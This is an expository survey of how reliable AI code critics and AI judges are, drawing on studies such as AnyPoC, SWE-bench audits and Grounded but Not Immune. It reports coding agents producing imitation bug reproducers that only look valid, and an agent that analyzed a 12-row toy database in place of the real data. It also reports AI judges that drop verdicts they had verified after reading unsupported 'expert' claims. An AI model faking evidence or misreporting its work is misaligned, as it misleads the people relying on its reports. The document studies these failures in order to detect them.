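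A failing test is objective evidence of what happened when the program ran, but both reviewers could see the same failure and still disagree about whether it was a bug. Presumably they disagreed about whether the developers had promised the property or whether anyone would use such an input. Specialists in each package might have agreed more often. The study had no comparable set of prose reports, so it doesn't show whether the tests made the reviewers more or less likely to agree.

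Agreement was even lower among Meta's automatic filters. On 531 weak catches, kappa was close to zero between the rules and the AI models' scores, and at most 0.20 between two AI scores. Becker and colleagues suggest that the filters may be picking up different signs of a bug. In support, they note that the filters classified more catches as real bugs on changes that reviewers had not accepted than on accepted ones. That pattern was clear for tests from the simpler method, but for tests based on the developer's intent, only one of six comparisons was statistically significant.

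### Taking the rule from the specification

An agent that derives its properties from the code can mistake a bug for the intended behavior. In *Spec-Driven PBT* (November 2026), Shukla, Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent this by having an agent write its first properties from a requirements document before opening the code. They compared it with an agent that saw only the code and was modeled on the one by Maaz and colleagues. Both agents used Claude Opus 5 to test 25 applications that AI agents had built from such documents.

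The agent with the document found 126 apparent bugs and the agent without it found 113. Both found 70 of these, so nearly 60% of the 169 distinct bugs turned up in only one set. The agent with the document more often found violations of the product's rules. In an Instagram clone, for example, it found that a request to follow a private account stayed pending after the account became public, even though anyone should be able to follow a public account immediately. The agent without the document found more crashes caused by malformed input.

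Starting from the specification did not reduce false alarms, which were rare for both agents. An AI reviewer that didn't know which agent had written which test linked 193 of 204 failing tests (95%) to a bug for the agent given the specification, and 186 of 193 (96%) for the other. These rates can't be compared directly with the much lower 56% in the earlier study, because the model was newer, freshly generated applications probably contain more bugs than popular libraries, and the reviewer was itself Claude Opus 5, so it may have shared the agents' misunderstandings. The researchers checked 25 of the apparent bugs by hand and agreed with the reviewer on all of them.

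The specification was most useful for deciding which code was wrong. In an imitation of the chat service Discord, the requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove someone of equal rank. The application implemented this rule in two places. One incorrectly hid the "remove" button for members of equal rank, while the other correctly allowed the removal. Tests from both agents failed on this case. But the test from the code-only agent checked only that the two places matched, and that agent proposed changing the correct one, which would have made the test pass but violated the requirements.

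This approach depends on a good specification. The documents in this experiment were thorough, and Shukla and colleagues expect worse results when the specification is thin or out of date.

### Benchmarks that reject correct solutions

Tests written by experienced human developers can also require the wrong behavior. SWE-bench is a collection of tasks for coding agents, taken from resolved issues in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue text and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the original fix. For a 500-task version called SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each task to remove unfair ones.

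Many unfair tasks remained. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% turned out to have serious problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue asked a tool to use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so they failed on any solution that did not happen to use that name.
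- In 18.8%, the tests required behavior that the task didn't ask for. One original fix had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had struggled with. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, though the unaudited tasks may include more.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, partly because of overly strict tests. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding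 test is broken*, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI judges to look for overly strict tests by comparing each task's description with its tests. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged task, the issue described a crash in Django's date selector when someone submitted an enormous year. The hidden test required the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which wasn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that returned the submitted values instead would stop the crash but fail the test.

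To check the judges' flags, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests that seemed too strict in SWE-bench Verified, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because loosening a test lets more patches through. When the researchers had the model loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that the original tests wrongly rejected.

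The tests in SWE-bench Verified are also too lenient in places. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened them, and about 20% of the patches that had previously passed then failed (2,184 of 11,041). Some of the new tests may be too strict.

These errors affect research on AI judges as well as benchmark scores. Guo and colleagues, for example, used projects' official tests to decide which patches were defective. If one of those tests expected the wrong behavior, a judge that correctly accepted a patch failing that test would have been marked wrong.

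## Can an AI critic produce evidence that only looks valid?

A test that expects the wrong result at least runs the real program and shows what it did. Some of the artifacts that AI agents produce don't even do that. Suppose that a project's `gcd` function is correct, but a critic claims that it never finishes and attaches this file:

```python
# Reproducer: gcd never finishes for 35 and 21
def gcd(a, b):
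    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)

assert gcd(35, 21) == 7
```

Running the file produces a recursion error, as the critic predicted, and the expected result of 7 is right. But the file defines its own faulty `gcd` and never calls the project's function, so the error proves nothing about the project.

In their study of AnyPoC, Zhao and colleagues counted imitations of this kind as invalid reproducers. They also rejected reproducers that stopped with an unrelated error, and those that relied on internal functions, invalid data or an unrealistic setup when ordinary use could have triggered the bug.

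The setup that runs the tests can also cause unrelated errors. When Farrag reran the fix-guided filter on a busy Windows computer, many correct programs failed their own tests because the original code counted each process's startup time toward the program's time limit and sometimes checked for a result before it had arrived. Farrag fixed both problems, but the filter's input generator had also given some QuixBugs programs malformed graphs. In two cases, the filter overturned a rejection because the original program and the judge's fix behaved the same way on these inputs, which is not evidence of how either handles a well-formed graph.

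### How AnyPoC checks its own reproducers

Zhao and colleagues blame bad reproducers on a bias toward apparent success. An agent that has to produce a reproducer tends to return something that looks like one, whether or not the bug exists. AnyPoC therefore divides the work among three AI agents:

1. The *analyzer* studies the report and the code, and works out what would cause the alleged bug and what evidence would prove it. If it finds that the report is wrong, as it did for Wasmtime, the process ends there.
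2. The *generator* writes a reproducer and revises it until it triggers the bug. It then reduces the reproducer to the essentials, runs it again and saves the logs. It can give up at any point.
3. The *checker* receives the report, the reproducer and the logs, and decides what a real failure should look like. It copies the reproducer into a fresh workspace, runs it and looks for that failure. It also considers whether a real user or attacker could cause it.

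Running the reproducer in a fresh workspace guards against one that works only because of something the generator left behind, such as an edited source file. The checker can't see the generator's reasoning, which could lead it to treat an ambiguous result as a success, and it is told to trust its own run over the generator's logs. In one case, a report claimed that a program converted a 64-bit number to 32 bits, which could corrupt the number. The checker decided that a real failure would trigger a tool that detects such errors. It ran the reproducer in several configurations, got no warning, and rejected the reproducer.

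The checker isn't completely independent of the generator, though. It reads the generator's logs before its own run, and the main experiment used the same AI model for all three roles, so the checker could repeat the generator's mistakes.

### Testing AnyPoC on true and false reports

That experiment used 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large systems, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. An AI bug finder wrote half of each group and people wrote the rest. Zhao and colleagues compared two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with versions of AnyPoC built on the same agents and models. Each had to return a valid reproducer or report that it could not produce one, and the researchers checked every reproducer by hand.

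Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex failed to reject 85%. AnyPoC correctly rejected 85% when built on Claude Code and 96% when built on Codex. It also produced more valid reproducers for the true reports: 62 instead of 43 with Claude Code, and 61 instead of 47 with Codex. Each column below covers 48 reports:

| System | False reports rejected (AI-written) | False reports rejected (human-written) | Valid reproducers for true reports (AI-written) | Valid reproducers for true reports (human-written) |
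|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 | 3 | 26 | 17 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 42 | 40 | 38 | 24 |
| Codex | 6 | 8 | 23 | 24 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 45 | 47 | 35 | 26 |

Claude Code returned a reproducer for 94 of the 96 true reports and 92 of the 96 false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so having a reproducer was almost no evidence that the bug was real. The ratio was 1.06 for Codex, 4.9 for AnyPoC with Claude Code, and about 16 for AnyPoC with Codex, although the last figure depends on only four false reports for which AnyPoC returned a reproducer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models in this experiment, and newer ones may return fewer bad reproducers.

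The choice of reports favored AnyPoC. The researchers drew the false AI-written reports at random from those AnyPoC had already rejected, and confirmed they were false. This sampling left out any false report for which AnyPoC had earlier produced a convincing but invalid reproducer. The true AI-written reports may also favor AnyPoC, because the researchers had used it to search for real bugs among the bug finder's reports.

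The human-written reports avoid both problems because they came from the projects' bug trackers. AnyPoC rejected 40 or 47 of the 48 false ones, depending on the version, while the general agents rejected three or eight. Its advantage in rejecting false reports therefore doesn't depend on the selection. The gain in valid reproducers was less consistent, since the Codex version produced only two more than Codex alone. All the agents had internet access and might have found discussions of these bugs online, but the researchers found no sign of cheating in the logs.

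Half of the reports in this experiment were true, but a rater may see a far smaller share in practice. The AI-written reports came from a pool of 1,214, of which only 48 (4%) were true, and the experiment included all 48. If 40 of 1,000 reports were true and the error rates stayed the same, AnyPoC with Claude Code would return reproducers for about 28 true reports and 140 false ones, and AnyPoC with Codex for about 26 true and 40 false. Claude Code alone would return them for 39 true reports and 920 false ones. AnyPoC would save a rater a great deal of work, but the rater would still need to check its reproducers.

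AnyPoC also rejected many true reports, 28 with Claude Code and 33 with Codex. The general agents had rejected only two and nine.

### What the extra checking costs

AnyPoC cost about twice as much per report as the agent it was built on, at $5.02 instead of $2.42 with Claude Code and $2.61 instead of $1.26 with Codex. To see whether extra spending alone would help, Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Code twice on every report, for a combined $4.67 per report. At least one run produced a valid reproducer for 56 of the true reports, not far below AnyPoC's 62. But the two runs left people with 366 reproducers to check, compared with 82 from AnyPoC.

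On the 192 reports, AnyPoC cost about $499 more than a single run of Claude Code and left 104 fewer reproducers to check. That comes to $4.80 for each check avoided, which is worthwhile if a check takes a skilled programmer more than a few minutes.

Most of the filtering happened before AnyPoC wrote a reproducer. On average across the two versions, the analyzer rejected 62.5 of the 96 false reports and the generator gave up on another 18. That left 15.5 bad reproducers, of which the checker's independent rerun stopped 6.5, or about 40%, and let nine through. These counts don't show what would happen without one of the agents, because another might have caught some of the same reports.

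The researchers did switch off one component, a collection of notes on building and debugging each project that AnyPoC updates as it works. In this comparison, which left out the analyzer, the notes raised the number of valid reproducers for the 96 true reports from 56 to 65 and cut the average cost by 7%. The researchers didn't test whether the notes also help the generator recognize false reports.

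### When a judge hears only the claim

A critic can also claim that a test failed without supplying the test, and an AI judge may accept the claim. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 AI models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 buggy high-school Python programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If accepting feedback is like confirming a flag, the false-confirmation rate was above 75% and the likelihood ratio was at most 1.3. But every program had a bug, so the judges had some reason to expect criticism to be right.

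Claims about test results may have little effect on AI judges. Farrag cites *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (2026), in which Zhan, Wang and colleagues told two AI judges that all tests had passed and found no significant effect on their judgments. This result doesn't rule out a small effect, and a claim that a test *failed* might affect judges differently.

A verdict from an apparent authority can be much more persuasive. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges the record of an agent's work, along with tools to inspect the result and run code. They then asked each judge again, with a note that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note contained no evidence. These are the results for 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

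| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 of 395 (37%) | 67 of 105 (64%) |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 129 of 357 (36%) | 68 of 143 (48%) |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 47 of 392 (12%) | 26 of 108 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 393 (3%) | 8 of 107 (7%) |

Every judge changed its verdict more often when the first one had been wrong. But most first verdicts were right, so Opus's accuracy still fell from 79% to 63%. Sonnet may have kept its verdicts here because it was judging its own work. On the other four sets of tasks, the notes led it to reverse 10% to 27% of its correct verdicts.

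False claims of failure matter most for a critic that reports flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, they led the four judges to reverse 21% of their correct acceptances, while false claims of success led them to reverse 36% of their correct rejections. On the other task sets, false claims of failure were more persuasive than false claims of success.

The tools didn't protect the judges, because the judges often found the right answer and then set it aside. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly added 200 customer records to a database but still marked the work as failed, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment". A panel of AI models classified about 70% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases of this kind.

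In other cases, the judge stopped checking too soon. One agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees, but it built a toy version with 12 rows and analyzed that instead. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note claiming that an expert had found the work complete, the judge looked only at the 12 rows and rated it 95% complete. A rater who trusts a critic's summary could overlook an imitation reproducer in the same way.

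The source and wording of a claim also affect whether a judge accepts it. In a separate test, Sonnet had to mark which types of error appeared in a failed piece of work after reading a note that listed every type. Sonnet marked 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked when the note cited a domain expert, 54% when it cited an automated checker, and 38% when it cited another AI judge. In a related comparison, Sonnet marked 65% when the note listed the errors as present and 22% when it listed them as needing verification. A critic that has no test to support a suspicion would therefore probably mislead a judge less by asking the judge to check it than by stating it as fact.

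Brown and colleagues also tried telling Sonnet not to defer to earlier verdicts. With this instruction, the notes overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but they also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Making Sonnet cite evidence for each requirement barely helped, as the notes still overturned 16% of correct verdicts.

A claim of expert authority can also influence a judge that compares two answers. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, told a small Qwen model that the first of two answers followed an expert handbook. When the model had to pick the correct program repair, this note raised its accuracy from 74% to 79% if the correct repair came first and lowered it from 80% to 73% if it came second. But when the model had to pick the test with the right expected result, the note lowered its accuracy whichever test was correct, so the model wasn't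 simply favoring the answer the note endorsed. One of the study's Qwen models gave a usable verdict only about 44% of the time, so some of these differences may reflect which cases the model answered.

Misleading text inside the code can have similar effects. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 AI judges and found all of them sensitive to superficial changes such as misleading comments. Moon, Hwang and colleagues, in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, found that superficial features still swayed judges that had to write test cases before giving a score.

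### How to check an artifact

A rater should therefore find out what an artifact does before considering the critic's explanation of it. AnyPoC's results support rerunning the artifact independently, but also show that a rerun alone lets many bad artifacts through. For the flag on the broken `gcd`, a fuller check has four steps:

1. Rerun the test in a clean copy of the project, after writing down what the claimed flaw should cause. Here, that is a recursion error after repeated calls to `gcd(14, 21)`. An error about a missing library would not count.
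2. Confirm that the test reaches the project's own code. Python's error message lists the file and line of each call, so the rater can see whether the failing `gcd` belongs to the project or to the test file. The rater can also temporarily make the project's function return 0. The test should then fail because 0 is not 7. If it still ends in a recursion error, it is running some other function.
3. Run the same test on a version that lacks the alleged defect but is otherwise identical. With the last line changed to `gcd(b, a % b)`, the function goes from (35, 21) to (21, 14), (14, 7) and (7, 0), and returns 7. If the critic had instead blamed a missing check for text inputs, adding that check would not stop the recursion error, so the flag would be false.
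4. Decide whether the expected result is right, using the definition of a greatest common divisor rather than the critic's explanation. The answer is 7, so the flag is true.

In the third step, the rater should check that the corrected version doesn't simply return 7 whenever the inputs are 35 and 21, because such a change would pass the test whatever caused the failure.

If no corrected version is available, a second input can serve as the comparison. One Firefox bug that AnyPoC found slowed the browser's JavaScript engine but caused no error or wrong answer. The slowdown occurred when a program put a minus sign in front of the text "2147483648", a number just too large for the engine's fast method. AnyPoC's reproducer did this 200,000 times, then did the same with "42". The first loop took 165 milliseconds and the second took 5, so the loop itself did not cause the delay.

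The first three steps are largely mechanical, so a program can do much of the work. The fourth takes judgment, and it is the only step that shows the flag on `common` is wrong. If an AI judge does this step, it should not know which result the critic expects.

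## What follows when the critic cannot produce a failing test?

A rater who accepts only flags with valid artifacts will dismiss some true flaws. AnyPoC, for example, returned no valid reproducer for about a third of true reports. How many true flaws the rater dismisses depends on how often a critic can find a failing case for a real flaw, and on whether a failing case can show that kind of flaw at all.

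### Breaking programs that are known to be wrong

The Universal Online Judge, a Chinese website for programming contests, runs each submitted program on a fixed set of tests. If the program passes, other users can still "hack" it by submitting an input on which it fails. The site checks that the input is allowed, gets the right answer from a reference solution and compares it with the program's answer.

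Xu, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Problem Solving*, 2026) collected 1,046 programs that had passed all the standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. They told AI models that each program was faulty and gave them one attempt to find such an input. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 44% of the programs and GPT-5 on 38%. On 479 programs that failed the standard tests, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 61% and GPT-5 on 52%.

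More attempts helped a great deal. With up to 100 attempts per program, Gemini broke 93 of a sample of 100 hacked programs. Most failures that persisted after repeated attempts involved errors that only a very specific input would expose, or programs that made random choices. But the researchers could use the site's reference solution to recognize the attempt that worked. A critic of ordinary code has no such solution, so it would have to decide which of its 100 tests had the right expected result.

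In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models more help. Their agent could run the faulty program on small inputs, calculate how many steps it would need on large ones, and revise failed attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of the programs, GPT-5 mini 51% and Gemini 3 Flash 36%. DeepSeek broke only 24% with its reasoning mode off. Revision mattered less, since GPT-5 mini still broke 47% without it.

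Models did far worse in February 2025 on REFUTE, an earlier benchmark of 324 faulty contest programs. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for under 9% of them even when it could run code, although its contest rating implied that it could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch. Showing models a correct solution didn't close the gap. The benchmarks use different programs, so the rise from 9% to 44% doesn't measure progress exactly. However, Xu and colleagues found that only 42 of the REFUTE programs had errors that standard tests miss, which should have made REFUTE the easier benchmark. Developers have since replaced all these models, and current ones probably do better.

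How much weight a rater should give a missing counterexample therefore depends on how often the critic finds one for a true flaw. Suppose half of a critic's flags are true and it never finds a valid counterexample for a false one. If it finds one for 44% of the true flaws, 36% of the flags without a counterexample are still true. If it finds one for 93%, only 7% are. Raters have more reason to discard such flags as critics improve, but only for flaws that a counterexample can show.

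A critic can also be right about a flaw that it can't trigger. Xu and colleagues had Gemini both break and repair 216 programs with hidden errors, with one attempt at each. It correctly repaired 42 of the 117 programs it failed to break. The researchers suspect that models sometimes recognize a familiar mistake without working out when it matters. In C++, for example, `(a - b) % m` gives −2 when a is 3, b is 5 and m is 7, but contest problems usually require the positive remainder, 5. A model may add m out of habit without finding an input where a is smaller than b. Comparing the original with the repair on many inputs, as Farrag did, could find the counterexample.

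### Turning an issue report into a failing test

Contest problems have precise rules, while a bug report on an open-source project may be a few vague sentences. SWT-bench and TDD-Bench Verified are collections of issues that developers later fixed. An AI system receives the issue and the old code, and has to write a test that fails on that code and passes after the developer's fix. Since the developers acted on every issue, the share of issues for which the system fails to write such a test gives a rough idea of how often a true flaw would go without valid evidence.

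Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, built a system called e-Otter++ for this task. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote a valid test for 63% of the 449 issues in TDD-Bench Verified and 52.5% of the 276 in SWT-bench Lite. GPT-4o managed 19% on TDD-Bench Verified when the researchers simply asked it for a test. The system works in four steps:

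1. It writes ten tests from different prompts. Some prompts leave out part of the context, and others reword the issue.
2. It runs each test on the old code and asks an AI model whether the test fails for the reason given in the issue. If not, it revises the test, up to ten times.
3. It runs the tests on five AI-written patches, which stand in for the fix that nobody has written yet, and prefers tests that pass on at least one of them.
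4. Among those, it prefers tests that fail on an assertion to tests that crash, and then picks the one that exercises the most changed lines.

A test can easily fail for the wrong reason. One issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, included a code snippet that used another library, NumPy, which the project didn't install. A model followed the snippet and wrote a test that needed NumPy, so the test couldn't reproduce the reported problem. Removing the snippet helped the model avoid this mistake.

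AI models sometimes misjudge whether a test fails for the right reason. GPT-4o approved 176 tests from an earlier version of the system, but 49 of them were invalid. It also rejected 128 of the 449 tests that the projects' developers had written. A critic that withdraws a flag whenever its test looks wrong would therefore withdraw some true flags.

Ahmed and colleagues also used generated tests to filter patches written by coding agents, and their results show that demanding evidence can mean rejecting correct patches. For an agent based on Claude 4 Opus, the filter raised the share of correct patches from 74% to 79% but discarded 27% of the correct ones. Out of every 100 patches, it removed about 20 correct ones and 11 wrong ones.

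Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and current models can probably write valid tests for more of the issues in TDD-Bench Verified. Those issues come from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 5 had resolved 97% of those tasks by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). But some of the 97% may come from memorized solutions, because OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 16% of the tasks, and reasonable fixes would often fail those tests.

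A better description of the problem also helps. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) reports that simple additions to the issue text significantly improved the tests. A critic that writes its own flags could include such details from the start, for example the exact input and the expected behavior.

### How many review comments can become tests?

Developers who review each other's code don't only report bugs. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tried to turn 1,313 human comments on open-source code changes into tests. Fewer than one in five made it into the benchmark:

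| Step | Comments left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect human comments | 1,313 | – |
| Have GPT-5.2 pick out concrete, checkable problems | 595 | They were questions, thanks, praise or concerns that a test couldn't reliably check |
| Have GPT-5.2 write a test that fails before the fix and passes after it | 481 | Three attempts produced no such test |
| Have a coding agent revise the code using the comment | 234 | The agent's revision never passed the test |

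Only 42 of the final 234 tests run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the source code, for example by searching for a certain name. Only 3% of the original comments, and 7% of those that described a concrete problem, ended up with a test of the program's behavior. More could probably have had one, because the last step removed 247 comments that already had a working test. But the model writing the tests could see the repaired code, which a critic reporting a new flaw can't.

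A test that searches the source code may check for one particular fix instead of the flaw. In a change to PostHog, an analytics tool, a programmer limited certain names to 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, a field type with no such limit. Claude Code also warned that longer names might fail to save, but suggested raising the limit or documenting it. The test looked for `TextField` in the source code, so Claude Code's comment earned no credit. A test that tried to save a 201-character name would have exposed the flaw without requiring a particular fix.

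Zhang and colleagues scored each AI reviewer by giving its comments to a coding agent and checking how many of the 234 tests the revised code passed. Claude Code scored 32%, Devin 25%, PR-Agent 23% and Codex 20%, though Codex wrote less than a quarter as many comments as Claude Code. For 41.5% of the tests, comments from at least one of the four led to code that passed. Human comments scored 100%, but only because the researchers had already removed those that the coding agent couldn't act on.

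These scores measure agreement with human reviewers, not whether the AI's comments were true. When two of the researchers examined 92 AI comments on six code changes, they judged 84% useful. The sample is small, but it suggests that most comments without a matching test were not mistakes.

### Which flaws can a test show?

Whether a missing test should count against a flag depends on the kind of flaw:

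| Kind of flaw | Example | How well a test can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A function that checks keyboard layouts raises an exception on `[1]` instead of returning False | Very well, because one run is enough |
| Wrong output | An order form accepts −3 as a quantity | Well, if the right result is clear |
| Slow execution | A program compares every pair of 100,000 entries, about 5 billion pairs in all | Well, if there is a time limit or a faster version for comparison |
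| Timing fault | Two withdrawals of $80 both read a balance of $100 before either one updates it | Poorly through repeated runs, but well if the test can force the order of events |
| Missing requirement | An online shop has no way to cancel an order | Well, if the requirements mention cancellation |
| Poor maintainability | A programmer writes `IS_COLAB` where the rest of the project uses `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` | Only by searching the source code |
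| Bad design | Two parts of a program keep separate copies of the same price list | Usually not until someone updates one copy and forgets the other |

The keyboard and `COLAB_GPU` examples come from human comments that Zhang and colleagues discuss. In the keyboard example, the reviewer's comment already contained the failing input, so writing the test mostly meant copying it. In the `COLAB_GPU` example, the reviewer wanted the code to follow the project's conventions. A test can check which name the code uses, but not whether consistency is worth a change.

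Timing faults are the most likely to mislead a rater, because they are serious bugs that can go undetected through many test runs. If the two withdrawals collide once in every 1,000 runs, a test that repeats them 100 times will miss the fault about 90% of the time. A better test would pause the first withdrawal after it reads the balance, let the second one finish, and then resume the first. To write such a test, the critic needs control over the program's timing, which it may not have.

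A failing test can't show that a requirement is missing from the specification. If the shop has no way to cancel orders, a test that tries to cancel one will fail whether or not the specification mentions cancellation. When the specification says that customers can cancel orders, the rater can check the test against it. Otherwise, the test reflects only the critic's opinion that the shop should offer this feature.

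A rule that every flag needs a test would therefore change what critics report as well as how often they are right. The AI reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study already raised fewer concerns than people did about design, documentation and maintainability, and more about unusual inputs and testing. Requiring tests would probably widen those differences.

### What does a passing test show?

When a critic's test for a suspected flaw passes, the result refutes a claim about that exact input, such as that `gcd(35, 21)` never finishes, but not a claim that `gcd` fails for some pair of numbers. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies this principle in a tool that searches for violations of a specification. The tool treats a run that breaks the specification as a refutation and any other outcome, including a clean run, as no verdict.

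A developer who has fixed a reported flaw faces a similar problem, because a test that used to fail and now passes may cover only part of the flaw. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, illustrates this with a function called `parse_quantity`, which should raise an error for any quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four changes:

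| Version | Change | −3 | 0 | Is the flaw fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reviewer reports the flaw | Accepted | Accepted | No |
| 1 | Developer reformats the code | Accepted | Accepted | No |
| 2 | Developer adds a check for negative numbers | Rejected | Accepted | No |
| 3 | Developer moves the check to a helper function and includes zero | Rejected | Rejected | Yes |
| 4 | Someone changes the helper function | Rejected | Accepted | No |

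Code review websites can mark a comment as outdated when the line it refers to changes. Anyone who assumes the flaw is then gone will be wrong from version 1 onward. Rerunning the reviewer's example, −3, gives the wrong answer about whether the flaw remains in versions 2 and 4. A second test with 0 gives the right answer for every version if someone reruns it after each change.

Alenezi compared such methods on 441 artificial histories of small Python programs, built around 12 kinds of flaw. The *false-resolution rate* is the share of versions still containing the flaw that a method declares fixed:

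| Method | False-resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Treat the flaw as fixed once the commented line changes | 73% |
| Rerun the reviewer's example | 37% |
| Run three tests, but stop after they first pass | 30% |
| Run three tests, and rerun them when code they depend on changes | 11% |

The method that stopped after its first success missed every case where a fixed flaw came back, while rerunning the three tests caught 80% of them. With five tests, the false-resolution rate fell to 3%.

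The tests behind the 11% figure came from the same hidden set of checks that determined whether a flaw was really fixed, so they were unusually well chosen. In a second experiment, an AI agent wrote three tests from the review comment and the original code alone, and another agent independently wrote the checks used for scoring. The false-resolution rate was 13% (95% confidence interval 0% to 26%). Some errors came from tests that missed a neighboring case, such as an empty input of a different type, and others came from unclear comments. The new scoring checks disagreed with the original ones on 92 of the 1,284 versions, partly because a comment about email addresses didn't make clear whether a domain could end in a dot.

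These rates depend on how Alenezi built the histories. For instance, he designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example, which raised the 37%. Real projects may have fewer such fixes. The experiment also covers only flaws in behavior, and Alenezi notes that many concerns about readability or design have no test to rerun.

A critic should attach more than one test. If it flags `parse_quantity` and includes tests for −3, 0 and 1, the developer can see that the function should give an error for zero and below but still accept 1. The extra tests would also help a rater understand the critic's claim.

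### Discard the flag, rank it lower or ask an expert?

A project can discard flags that come without a convincing artifact, put them at the bottom of the rater's list, or send them to an expert. Nobody appears to have compared these policies in an experiment, but the earlier invented example illustrates the tradeoffs. Of its 100 flags, 68 had no convincing artifact, and 14 of those were true.

Suppose that an ordinary rater spends five minutes on each of these flags and, as before, accepts 80% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. The rater has time for 20, and their order on the list is no better than random. An expert spends 15 minutes on each and accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Counting the flags with convincing artifacts as well, the results are:

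| Policy | True flaws missed (of 40) | False flaws confirmed (of 60) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 14 | 6 | None |
| Rank lower, and read 20 | 11 | 14 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Send all to an expert | 1 | 11 | 17 hours |

Discarding the flags saves the most time and confirms the fewest false flaws, but it misses a third of the true ones. It suits a critic that flags many minor problems. It is risky if one missed flaw could expose customers' data.

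In this example, ranking the unbacked flags lower recovers only three true flaws and leads the rater to confirm eight more false ones, because the rater still judges the flags by their prose and most of them are false. The policy would work better if the critic could sort the unbacked flags by how likely they were to be true. If raters never reach the bottom of the list, ranking flags lower has the same effect as discarding them.

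The expert finds nearly all the true flaws but spends about 80 minutes on each additional one. That may be reasonable for a security hole but far too long for a badly named variable. The 90% and 10% are also optimistic guesses. An expert who reads 68 flags in a row, most of them false, may start dismissing them too quickly.

A project can set different policies for different kinds of suspected flaws. If a critic with a working copy of the software claims that a simple input causes a crash, and 100 attempts fail to produce the crash, the project can reasonably discard the flag. If the critic describes a timing fault that could corrupt payments, an expert should look at it even without a test. Comments on naming and code style can be reviewed last. The critic would therefore have to report what kind of flaw it suspects, which inputs it tried, and whether it failed to trigger the flaw or couldn't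 run the software at all.

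## What can a machine-checked refutation show about a mathematical claim?

An AI critic can write a machine-checked refutation of a mathematical claim in Lean, a *proof assistant*. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. They write a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and theorems already in the system.

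The background section mentioned the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. In Lean, a refutation looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem claim_is_false :
    ¬ (∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∀ means "for every", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean. The proof begins after `:= by`. Its first line assumes the claim is true and names this assumption `h`. The second line applies the assumption to 40, which would make 1,681 a prime number. The third line runs an arithmetic command that shows 1,681 is not prime. This contradicts the assumption, so the claim is false.

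A rater who trusts Lean can skip the last three lines but still has to read the statement above them:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is 40² + 40 + 41 something other than a prime? | Lean |
| Does that contradict the formal statement? | Lean |
| Do `ℕ`, `Nat.Prime` and the formula mean what the author meant? | The rater |
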